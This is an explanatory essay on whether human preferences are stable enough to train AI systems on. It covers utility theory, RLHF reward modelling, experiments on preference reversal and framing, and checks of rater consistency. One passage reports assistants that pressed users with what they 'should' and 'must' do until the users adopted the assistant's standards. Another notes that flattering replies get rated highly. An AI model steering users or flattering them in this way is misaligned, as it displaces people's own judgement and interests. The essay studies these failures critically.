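# Are human preferences well enough defined to be a target for AI systems?

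## What it means to use preferences as a target

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. People may show a preference by choosing, state it in words, or hold it as a judgement without doing either. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, preferences are the usual target. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better and train the system to produce more of the better kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who criticise this practice in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it dominant. Using preferences as a target means that the system should satisfy them and that its developers measure success by whether it does. This works only if people have preferences definite enough to aim at.

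Suppose a nurse has two job offers and asks an AI assistant to help her choose. A large hospital in another city would pay her much more. A clinic twenty minutes from her parents would give her work she already knows she likes. On Monday she asks which job is better for her career, and ends up leaning towards the hospital. On Thursday, with the offers unchanged, she asks which one she would regret turning down, and leans towards the clinic. An assistant instructed to satisfy her preferences has to work out what, if anything, these two answers are evidence of.

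Requests like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled 1 million conversations with the company's AI assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026, and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these were from people asking what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of that group asked about work and careers. In a survey of 121 people, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, though the participants were already heavy users. People also want different kinds of help. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) offered participants roles ranging from "Decide what I should do" to "Help me work it out myself". Someone who asks a chatbot to decide assumes there is an answer that somebody else could find, while someone who wants help working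 it out may not have an answer yet.

### Four ways of not knowing what one wants

The nurse says that she doesn't know what she wants. At least four different conditions fit that sentence.

She may have a preference and report it badly. Perhaps she has wanted the clinic job for weeks, but the question about her career prompted her to give the answer expected of an ambitious person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that a wish for privacy or status can influence what people say they prefer. In this case she does have a ranking, and the problem is how she was asked. The assistant should rephrase the question, compare her answers with what she has said and done elsewhere, and put more trust in the answers that agree.

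Alternatively, she may not have found out yet which job she prefers. If she knew the clinic's shift pattern, or had a quiet weekend to think, she would settle on one job, and any sensible way of deciding would lead her to the same one. Philosophers call such a gap uniquely resolvable. Rewording the question does little for her because she lacks information or time. The assistant can supply the information and avoid rushing her.

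A harder possibility is that she has no preference between the two jobs. Her present views may be compatible with several rankings, so that the one she ends up with depends on which considerations come up. Or reflection may never settle the question, because the advantages of each job can't be measured on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Further questioning can do harm here, because the nurse will eventually give an answer, and the assistant will then try to satisfy a preference that it helped to create. It would do better to tell her that the choice looks open, explain the reasons for taking each job, and let her choose.

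Finally, she may have a clear preference that will change. Today she firmly wants the hospital, but in three years, with a sick father, she would want the clinic. Better questions cannot fix this, because her answer today correctly reports what she wants today. The assistant needs a rule for whether her present or later ranking counts, and measuring the rankings cannot provide that rule.

All four conditions can leave the same record, with the hospital chosen on Monday and the clinic on Thursday, so it is easy to apply the remedy for one to another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make a related point in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) about the ratings that developers collect for training. They would exclude or discount non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no view. For constructed preferences, which people form while answering, they recommend better questions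 and cautious interpretation. If the questionnaire causes the inconsistency, they would fix the questionnaire. They would give full weight in training only to genuine preferences.

Assistants in use do not always respect such differences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a pattern of conversations in which the assistant judged users' choices about careers, spending and dating, and told them what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values. The users often adopted the assistant's standards. If such a user had no settled view at first, a later check would find their preference satisfied, but the check would be close to worthless because the preference came from the assistant.

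### What orderly preferences would look like

Decision theorists define well-behaved preferences precisely, and much of AI training borrows from their definition. Completeness means that a person can compare any two options, either ranking one above the other or judging them equally good. Transitivity means that if she judges A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she judges A at least as good as C. Independence of wording means that her ranking doesn't change when the same facts are described differently, a condition that people often fail in experiments.

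The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if she is always willing to pay for the next swap, whatever trades she has already made. A collector with the same preferences who refuses to trade after one round loses only 30 cents. Preferences can also violate transitivity simply because some differences are too small to notice. Imagine a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but the first and last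 taste different, and a drinker may prefer one to the other.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. If a person's preferences meet four axioms, there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that her ranking of two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. That the wording of a choice makes no difference is a separate assumption, already built into the theorem because it concerns rankings of outcomes.

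The nurse's numbers are easy to construct. The hospital job gets a 1, and ending up with neither job gets a 0. The clinic job's score comes from the gamble between those two outcomes that she would consider exactly as good as the clinic job. If that gamble is an 80% chance of the hospital job and a 20% chance of neither, the clinic job scores 0.8. Suppose the hospital's offer is still waiting on a reference and the clinic wants a reply tonight. An assistant with her numbers could advise her to wait for the hospital if its offer is more than 80% likely to come through, and otherwise to accept the clinic job.

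This is useful, but it tells us less than the word "utility" suggests. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so her 0.8 cannot be compared with anyone else's. It doesn't measure happiness, and the theorem doesn't show whether her ranking is wise. The numbers only summarise preferences she already has, so if she cannot rank the two jobs, there is no complete ranking to summarise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences turn out to be incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

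The theorem does not show how to learn a person's ranking. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by what people choose, without reference to mental states. If a person takes X when Y was available, she has revealed that X is at least as good to her as Y. Her choices yield a coherent ranking only if they are consistent, which means that if she takes X over Y once, she must not take Y and reject X from another menu that contains both. Her ranking must also stay fixed from one choice to the next, and she must learn nothing new from the menu itself. For example, a visitor might stay for tea rather than go home, but leave if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This breaks the consistency rule, but it is sensible because the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer.

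Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, since a choice is an action and a preference is a state of mind. AI researchers adopted the practical part of it, inferring preferences from behaviour. Many recommender systems, for instance, treat whatever a user is most likely to engage with as what the user finds most rewarding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. The nurse might sign with the hospital under deadline pressure, enjoy clinic work more, and judge on reflection that a third job would have been best.

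### How preferences enter the training of an AI system

The standard route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages.

First, a rater sees a request and two replies and marks the better reply. Some datasets also allow a tie. In the labelling scheme that *RENEW* (2026) describes, 0 or 1 shows which reply won and 0.5 means "equally preferred", but there is no label for "I can't rank these". A rater who reads two replies to the nurse ranks the replies, not the jobs, and is usually someone other than the nurse.

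Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score. To connect scores with choices they generally use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two replies, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and P is one half. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, exp(−1.1) is about 0.333 and 1/1.333 is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that A wins three comparisons in four. A gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that this procedure is a binary logit, a standard economic model of choice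 between two options. The survey stresses that the result approximates people's preferences, because nobody observes a "true" reward to check it against.

In the last stage, the developers train the language model itself to produce replies with high scores. They subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier version. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lays out this set-up step by step. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

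The formula builds in the old axioms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists four assumptions that it says real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between numbers matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. Suppose raters pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by 75% to 25%. To match those results, each preferred reply would have to score about 1.1 higher than the one it beats, but the gaps around a closed loop have to add up to zero. The best the reward model can do is give all three replies the same score and predict a 50% chance for each pair, which represents the raters as indifferent when they had clear preferences.

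The 75% is ambiguous. Each rater might lean towards A and pick it three times in four. Three raters in four might always choose A while the fourth always chooses B. Or half the raters might firmly prefer A while the other half have no view and guess. The reward model ends up with the same gap of 1.1 in all three cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% split can be defensible when it reflects a weak preference, but they object that models of this type cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a habit of picking whichever reply came first.

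Defenders of the method can fairly reply that Bradley–Terry is a local approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents it this way and says that using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number. The doubts concern requests like the nurse's. For many other tasks the approximation is probably good enough. If one reply answers the question and the other doesn't, for example, raters have something definite to report.

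Human raters no longer supply all of the training signal. Anthropic, for example, has Claude criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles during training (Fortune, 2026). In its work on personal guidance, the company had one copy of Claude write two responses to each invented scenario and another copy grade them against those principles. People still had to write the principles and decide whether to favour what users want or what is good for them.

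### Preferences and interests

People can prefer things that are not in their interests. In its study of guidance, Anthropic looked for failures such as an assistant telling a user that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A user who was hoping to hear that might well rate the reply highly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's principles for the model, Anthropic defines helpfulness as something other than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and asks the model to care about people's "deep interests and intentions". The document describes what Anthropic wants, so evidence of how the model behaves has to come from elsewhere.

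Some of these gaps come from mistaken preferences, which the person would drop if she thought harder. But the economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that people also choose out of commitment, for instance to a moral rule or a tradition. The nurse might take the clinic job for her parents' sake, knowing that the hospital would be better for her. A system that served her interests would argue against the clinic, while one that served her preferences would help her write the acceptance letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from Sen's point that preference cannot be closely tied to both choice and welfare at once.

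Some philosophers hold that a good life consists in getting what one prefers, but few of them count every preference. They usually count only the preferences a person would keep with full information and clear thinking, and these are hard to identify. A system that aims directly at users' interests has to rely on a view of what is good for them, which may be worse than their own. A developer who adopts the goal "give users what they want" therefore still has to say whether it means satisfying their preferences or serving their interests.

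### What a usable target needs

For preferences to serve as a target, then, five things have to be true of them.

1. The answer exists before anyone asks for it. Otherwise the system is aiming at a by-product of the question.
2. Someone can recover it from what the person says, rates or does.
3. It covers the choices that the system will actually face. The nurse's view of these two jobs may be no guide to a third.
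4. It survives correction. If she favours the hospital only because she misread the salary, she would not want an assistant to act on that.
5. It has authority when preferences change, so that there is some reason for today's ranking to govern a life that she will be living in ten years' time.

These conditions can fail separately. When a person misreports a settled preference, only recovery fails, and better methods may solve the problem. But no method can recover a preference that doesn't exist, and the remaining conditions then have nothing to apply to.

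None of the five requires a perfect ranking of everything. Someone who has to pick one of five objects and knows that she prefers the first to all the others doesn't need to rank the other four. In *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that preferences are there to guide choice and that comparing options takes effort. He finds that the conditions preferences must meet for a single decision are "much weaker than completeness and transitivity". The nurse only needs to know whether one of her two offers is better. She can be inconsistent about holidays, or unable to rank cities she will never live in, and still have a preference here that an assistant could serve. Evidence that people break the axioms somewhere is therefore weak evidence that their preferences are useless for a given decision.

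Preferences must be better defined, though, to train a model than to guide an assistant in a conversation. The assistant faces one decision and can ask the user about it. A reward model has to score any reply to any request, including kinds of request that no rater ever saw, and it cannot ask the raters about cases their ratings don't cover. Developers who train on ratings therefore use them to settle far more than the raters had in mind.

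## Asking people what they prefer

The simplest way to find out what someone prefers is to ask her. Experimenters can test whether her answer reports a preference she already had by asking her again later, or by describing the same facts in different words. If it does, she should give the same answer unless something has changed her mind. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have run versions of this test since the 1960s, and people often fail it, in different ways.

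### Answers from people with no view

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had guessed. If each person either held a fixed view or guessed, about 30% would have held a fixed view. The other 70% would have matched their earlier answer half the time, which accounts for the remaining 35%.

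If people had changed their minds, which usually happens gradually, a person's 1958 answer should have predicted her 1960 answer better than her 1956 answer did. Converse found that the two predicted it about equally well. He argued that the only plausible explanation was a mixture of people who never change their answers and people who answer at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their views.

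Badly written questions could also have caused the instability. To check, Converse picked out people who cared enough about a topic to bring it up themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that topic were much more stable than other people's, and almost as stable as party loyalties, the most stable thing in the survey. Both groups answered the same questions, so bad wording alone doesn't explain the instability.

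A reanalysis of the same interviews, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes on policy. It allows that someone with a real attitude may still give different answers at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a related account by the political scientist John Zaller, in which people hold a mix of considerations and base their answers on whichever are on their minds. For example, someone may believe that private companies run power stations cheaply and also that government would serve poor districts better. She could answer one way in 1958 and the other in 1960 without guessing either time. The 30% figure therefore depends on Converse's all-or-nothing model, but his finding that people who care about a topic give more consistent answers does not depend on that model.

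### Questions that change the answer

Guesses have no direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found an inconsistency that does. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, meaning the average that a bet would pay if someone played it many times. This was one pair:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
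- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and said which they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

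Reversals like these make a money pump possible, as the stamp collector's preferences did. On average, the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above it. Applying those averages to the pair above gives prices of $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot. Suppose a student with those prices would still rather play the safe bet. An experimenter sells her the long shot for the $7.50 she says it is worth, swaps it for the safe bet, which she likes better, and buys the safe bet from her for $3.88. She ends up with no bet and $3.62 poorer.

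Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, since $4 is close to what the bet is worth, but $16 needs a large adjustment. Someone choosing between two bets can compare one chance with the other and one loss with the other, so the prize influences her less. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this account. The ratio of the two prizes predicted which bet people would price higher but had no relation to which they chose. The difference between the possible losses strongly predicted their choices but had no effect on their prices.

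The researchers also tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Suppose each participant has one true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let p be the probability that a participant truly prefers the safe bet. Under these assumptions, the researchers could calculate p(1 − p) from the observed answers. It cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits. At the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

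The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and their choices of the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted them and 3.06 when they didn't. Real money made little difference. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

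Perhaps unsurprisingly, people approach pricing and choosing differently, but their answers also shift when the task stays the same and only the description changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would accept the certain option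 under one description and refuse it under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman think people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 lives then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths.

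Another of their problems gives a more hopeful result. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, people could take $240 for certain or a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, they could accept a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% picked the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the other two options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are better whatever happens. When the researchers did the addition and showed these two combinations to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better one. People surely preferred more money to less in both versions, but in the first they didn't see that this preference applied.

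### Arbitrary prices

The amount people are willing to pay for a product can depend on things unrelated to it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment with 55 business students. The students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and wrote down whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. Both answers could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered $55.64 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16.09. The number affected what students offered for all six products.

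The students' rankings were much more stable. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security number. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, that anything can influence which price in the range they choose, and that they keep their later prices consistent with the first. If someone has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine, she will pay at least that for a better one. An observer who saw only her later decisions would think she had a settled preference.

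Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found that the arbitrary number had very little influence with ordinary market goods and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List reran another of the original experiments, in which people set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and in 2014 reported a considerably smaller effect than the original. The first study had only 11 students in each fifth, so its threefold differences were not very precise. It is still good evidence that an irrelevant number can change the price people set, but it doesn't reliably show how large the change usually is. Researchers have reproduced the preference reversal many times, so it supports a stronger conclusion.

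### Construction and noise

The psychologist Paul Slovic drew these findings together in his 1995 paper "The Construction of Preference". As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise him, people put an answer together when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than revealing a complete ranking they already have.

Slovic claims that the question helps to determine the answer. This differs from the claim that people are noisy. If each answer were a true preference plus a random error, the errors would cancel out over many answers, and a researcher could get a better estimate by asking more often. On Slovic's view, more answers to one kind of question give a more precise measurement of how people respond to that kind of question. For example, if a thousand students price the long shot, the average will settle near $7.50, and asking another thousand will not bring it closer to the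 ranking that the same students give when they choose.

A constructed preference also differs from a non-attitude. A student who prices the long shot too high does care about winning money and avoiding losses, and her price is partly evidence of that. She has difficulty combining the two, and the form of the question partly determines how she does it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats asking for a preference as an intervention in how it forms. This fits the behavior of the people who kept their later prices in line with their first one.

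*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives reason to doubt that asking people to explain their answers can separate settled preferences from improvised ones. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every other sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, raised this to at most 26%. Participants were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked quite different.

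Most participants then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. In a follow-up with tastes and smells, Hall (2010) found that people detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple for bitter grapefruit.

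The participants chose quickly between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. The nurse would notice if someone handed her the wrong employment contract. The participants had also made a real choice before the switch, and a few gave reasons that fitted only that choice, such as saying that the woman had smiled when the one in the swapped photo looked solemn. So the experiment shows that a fluent and confident explanation is weak evidence of a preference, but not that people had no preference between the faces.

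### Preferences that people discover

Economists at first distrusted the experiments. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the preference reversal as a finding that mattered for economics. Participants might have had too little money at stake to think hard, or they might have been indifferent, confused, or distrustful of psychologists. Grether and Plott designed experiments with real payments to rule out these explanations, and the reversals persisted.

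Plott later offered a different defence, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but don't immediately know what they are. They respond impulsively to unfamiliar choices. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they learn what they want, and their answers become consistent. The reversal experiments would then mostly show how inexperienced people choose.

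After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants who had reversed their preferences and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once the interviewer had explained the money pump, a series of trades that could exploit their inconsistent answers to take their money. Two changed nothing and insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt. But the interviewers pushed harder when participants resisted, so some participants may have changed their answers only to please them.

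In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which axioms, such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke an axiom she had endorsed, the experimenters showed her the conflict and let her reconsider. Many people kept the axiom and changed their choices. A 2019 working-paper version went further and concluded that most of the violations in its sample were mistakes. If people themselves regard an answer as a mistake, a system that aims to satisfy their preferences has little reason to treat it as final.

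In 1974, by contrast, Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people explicit arguments for an axiom they had broken, and the violations persisted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of studies since 2010 that test whether violations are mistakes, and notes that the main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just read a clear statement of a rule may adopt it because it sounds sensible, in which case the experiment has produced her preference for consistency.

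Whether people want to correct a choice that breaks an axiom may also depend on the axiom. A team including Varaine has reproduced and replicated Nielsen and Rehbeck's study with a focus on differences between axioms. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* explains why such differences might arise. Someone may break an axiom because her sense of the probabilities is blurred, and she would presumably want to correct that. She may also break it to avoid regret, and correcting her would then mean ignoring something she cares about.

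Even a willing revision doesn't establish that the person had the revised preference all along. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and wants her preferences to be transitive. She could achieve this by reversing any one of the three. For her to have discovered a preference she already had, she would need to reach the same ranking whichever comparison she reconsidered first. If the ranking depended on the order, she would have improved her preferences by making them more consistent, but she would have constructed the new preference rather than discovered it. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by counting how many people revise.

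Practice doesn't always help, either. In Ariely and colleagues' version of the noise experiment, 132 people from MIT heard an unpleasant noise. Some were asked whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, some were asked the same about 50 cents, and the rest saw no figure. In each of nine rounds, they then named the payment they wanted for hearing it again. The payments were real, and people often did hear the noise again. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. The researchers concluded that the effect did not fade with experience. Given the weaker results in replications, this is only moderate evidence against Plott's view.

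Plott's hypothesis is most convincing for choices that people make often and whose results they soon see, such as which coffee to buy. The nurse will choose between jobs a few times in her life, and she will never find out what the job she turned down would have been like. She may have a preference to discover, but she can't discover it by the kind of practice he had in mind.

### Wording a question to a user

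An assistant can expect steady answers when the user cares about a matter and has already thought about it. It can usually trust a ranking of similar things that differ plainly in quality, like the keyboard and the trackball. It can also trust a choice where one option is better in every respect, if the user can see this. Answers are much less steady when people have to put a price on something they don't normally price, weigh a probability against an amount, or take a side in an abstract dispute they have never considered. The nurse cares a great deal about her choice, but she has to weigh pay against closeness to her parents, which she has no practice doing.

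Some precautions are easy to take. The assistant should ask what salary she would want before it mentions any figure, because that figure may influence her answer. It should describe each job's risks both as the chance that things go well and as the chance that they don't. It should also let her say that she doesn't know. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change a lot when researchers add that option, which suggests that many people give an opinion only because the survey requires one.

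An AI system can also ask a person how sure she is of her preferences. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber reported experiments in which people valued lotteries and then said how certain they were. The less certain they were, the less their valuations responded to changes in the odds. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but high confidence proves little, because the students who reversed their preferences between bets had felt just as strongly about their choices as those who didn't.

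Repeating a question and rewording it detect different problems. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a question in separate sessions to find non-attitudes, because someone who guessed the first time will often guess differently the next. Repeating it within one conversation is less informative, since people remember what they said and try to be consistent. The researchers recommend rewording the question to find constructed preferences. A person can give one answer every week when the question is worded in terms of her career and another every week when it is worded in terms of regret, so repeating only one wording would make her preference look stable.

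A good way to vary the question for the nurse is to ask for a choice and then for a price. Suppose she says she would take the clinic at the salaries on offer. Later the assistant asks what the clinic would have to pay for her to choose it, and she names a figure $10,000 above its offer. The second question has probably made her think more about pay, as it did for the students pricing bets. Rather than average the two answers, the assistant can show her both, explain that the second question may have had this effect, and ask which answer she stands by. If she settles on the clinic, and still favours it a week later when the assistant starts from the salary instead, the assistant has fairly good evidence of a preference. If her answer changes with the question again, the assistant should tell her so before it helps her write to either employer.

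## Testing the ratings used to train AI systems

An assistant that doubts the nurse's answer can ask her again, but a developer who trains a model on ratings usually has only one answer from each rater to each item and can't get another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters rarely see the same item twice in the more widely used collections of ratings. Such data can't show how often raters would have contradicted themselves, so developers have to plan tests of consistency before they collect the ratings.

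### Four checks

Raters can be tested in the same way as the nurse. Repeating an item mainly detects non-attitudes, and rewording it mainly detects constructed preferences.

The simplest check is to repeat an item later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two. For scores out of 100, they treat two within 15 points of each other as the same.

The developer can also reword the item. Raters should give the same answer to "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" This check takes more skill to design, because someone has to judge whether two wordings ask the same thing. Asking whether a reply is accurate and complete, for example, is different from asking whether it is accurate.

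An easier test is for the developer to show a rater the same two replies again with their positions swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand reply both times is choosing by position, perhaps to finish faster.

Finally, the developer can compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Suppose a rater objects strongly to a reply that reveals a pupil's grades but accepts one that reveals a pupil's home address. She may have no settled view about privacy, she may have a real view that she hasn't fully worked out, or she may see a difference between the items that the developer missed. These possibilities make this check the hardest to interpret.

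All four checks can miss that raters understood the question differently. Suppose raters compare two replies to the nurse. One sets out the pay, pension and shifts of each job, and the other acknowledges how hard it is to choose between money and family. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the first, while one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the second. Each will answer the same way next week, with a synonym for "helpful", with the replies swapped, and on similar items. Both have real preferences, but they have answered different questions, so the majority only shows which reading of the word is more common. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting this by interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the question. Developers can also test whether groups of raters who otherwise score alike differ on particular items.

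### What a 75% majority can mean

If 75% of a panel's ratings prefer reply A to reply B, a reward model learns the same gap in score however that majority arose. Every rater might lean weakly towards A, picking it 75% of the time. Three in four might firmly prefer A while the fourth firmly prefers B. Or half might firmly prefer A while the other half guess. Asking each rater the same question twice can distinguish these panels. In the first, a rater picks A twice with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and B twice with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so she gives the same answer both times 62.5% of the time. In the second, every rater always repeats her answer. In the third, half the raters always repeat their answer and the guessers do so half the time, which averages to 75%.

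| Panel | Raters who give the same answer twice | Raters who chose B and choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans weakly towards A | 62.5% | 25% |
| Three in four firmly prefer A, one in four firmly prefers B | 100% | 100% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half guess | 75% | 50% |

The raters who chose B at first are the most informative. If everyone leans weakly towards A, these raters chose B by chance, and three quarters of them will choose A the second time. If the panel is firmly split, they will all choose B again.

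Asking raters again can mislead if the replies stay in the same positions. For example, half the raters might firmly prefer A while the other half always pick the reply on the left. If A is on the left half the time, it again wins 75% of the votes. Each rater gives the same answer both times when the positions don't change, so the panel looks firmly split. Only swapping the replies reveals the problem, because half the raters then change their answers.

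Results from real panels are harder to interpret because the panels mix all of these people and each rater can repeat only so many items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Someone who guessed on all 20 would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of matching her earlier answers at least 14 times. The check is therefore better at describing a panel than at identifying which raters are guessing.

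### Contradictions in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. The researchers paired prompts that had similar meanings and were rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

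Neither figure measures only how often people contradict themselves. The researchers matched the PRISM pairs by prompt, but raters scored the replies, which differed in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. A rater may have had good reason to score those replies differently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was about 55% in a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those to get different scores.

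The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that each pair made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart, and another 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 5% for a harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for a request about reverse-engineering software, and 24% for a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The wording that got 0 asked for a plan to maximise power output, and someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might take it for a question about efficiency.

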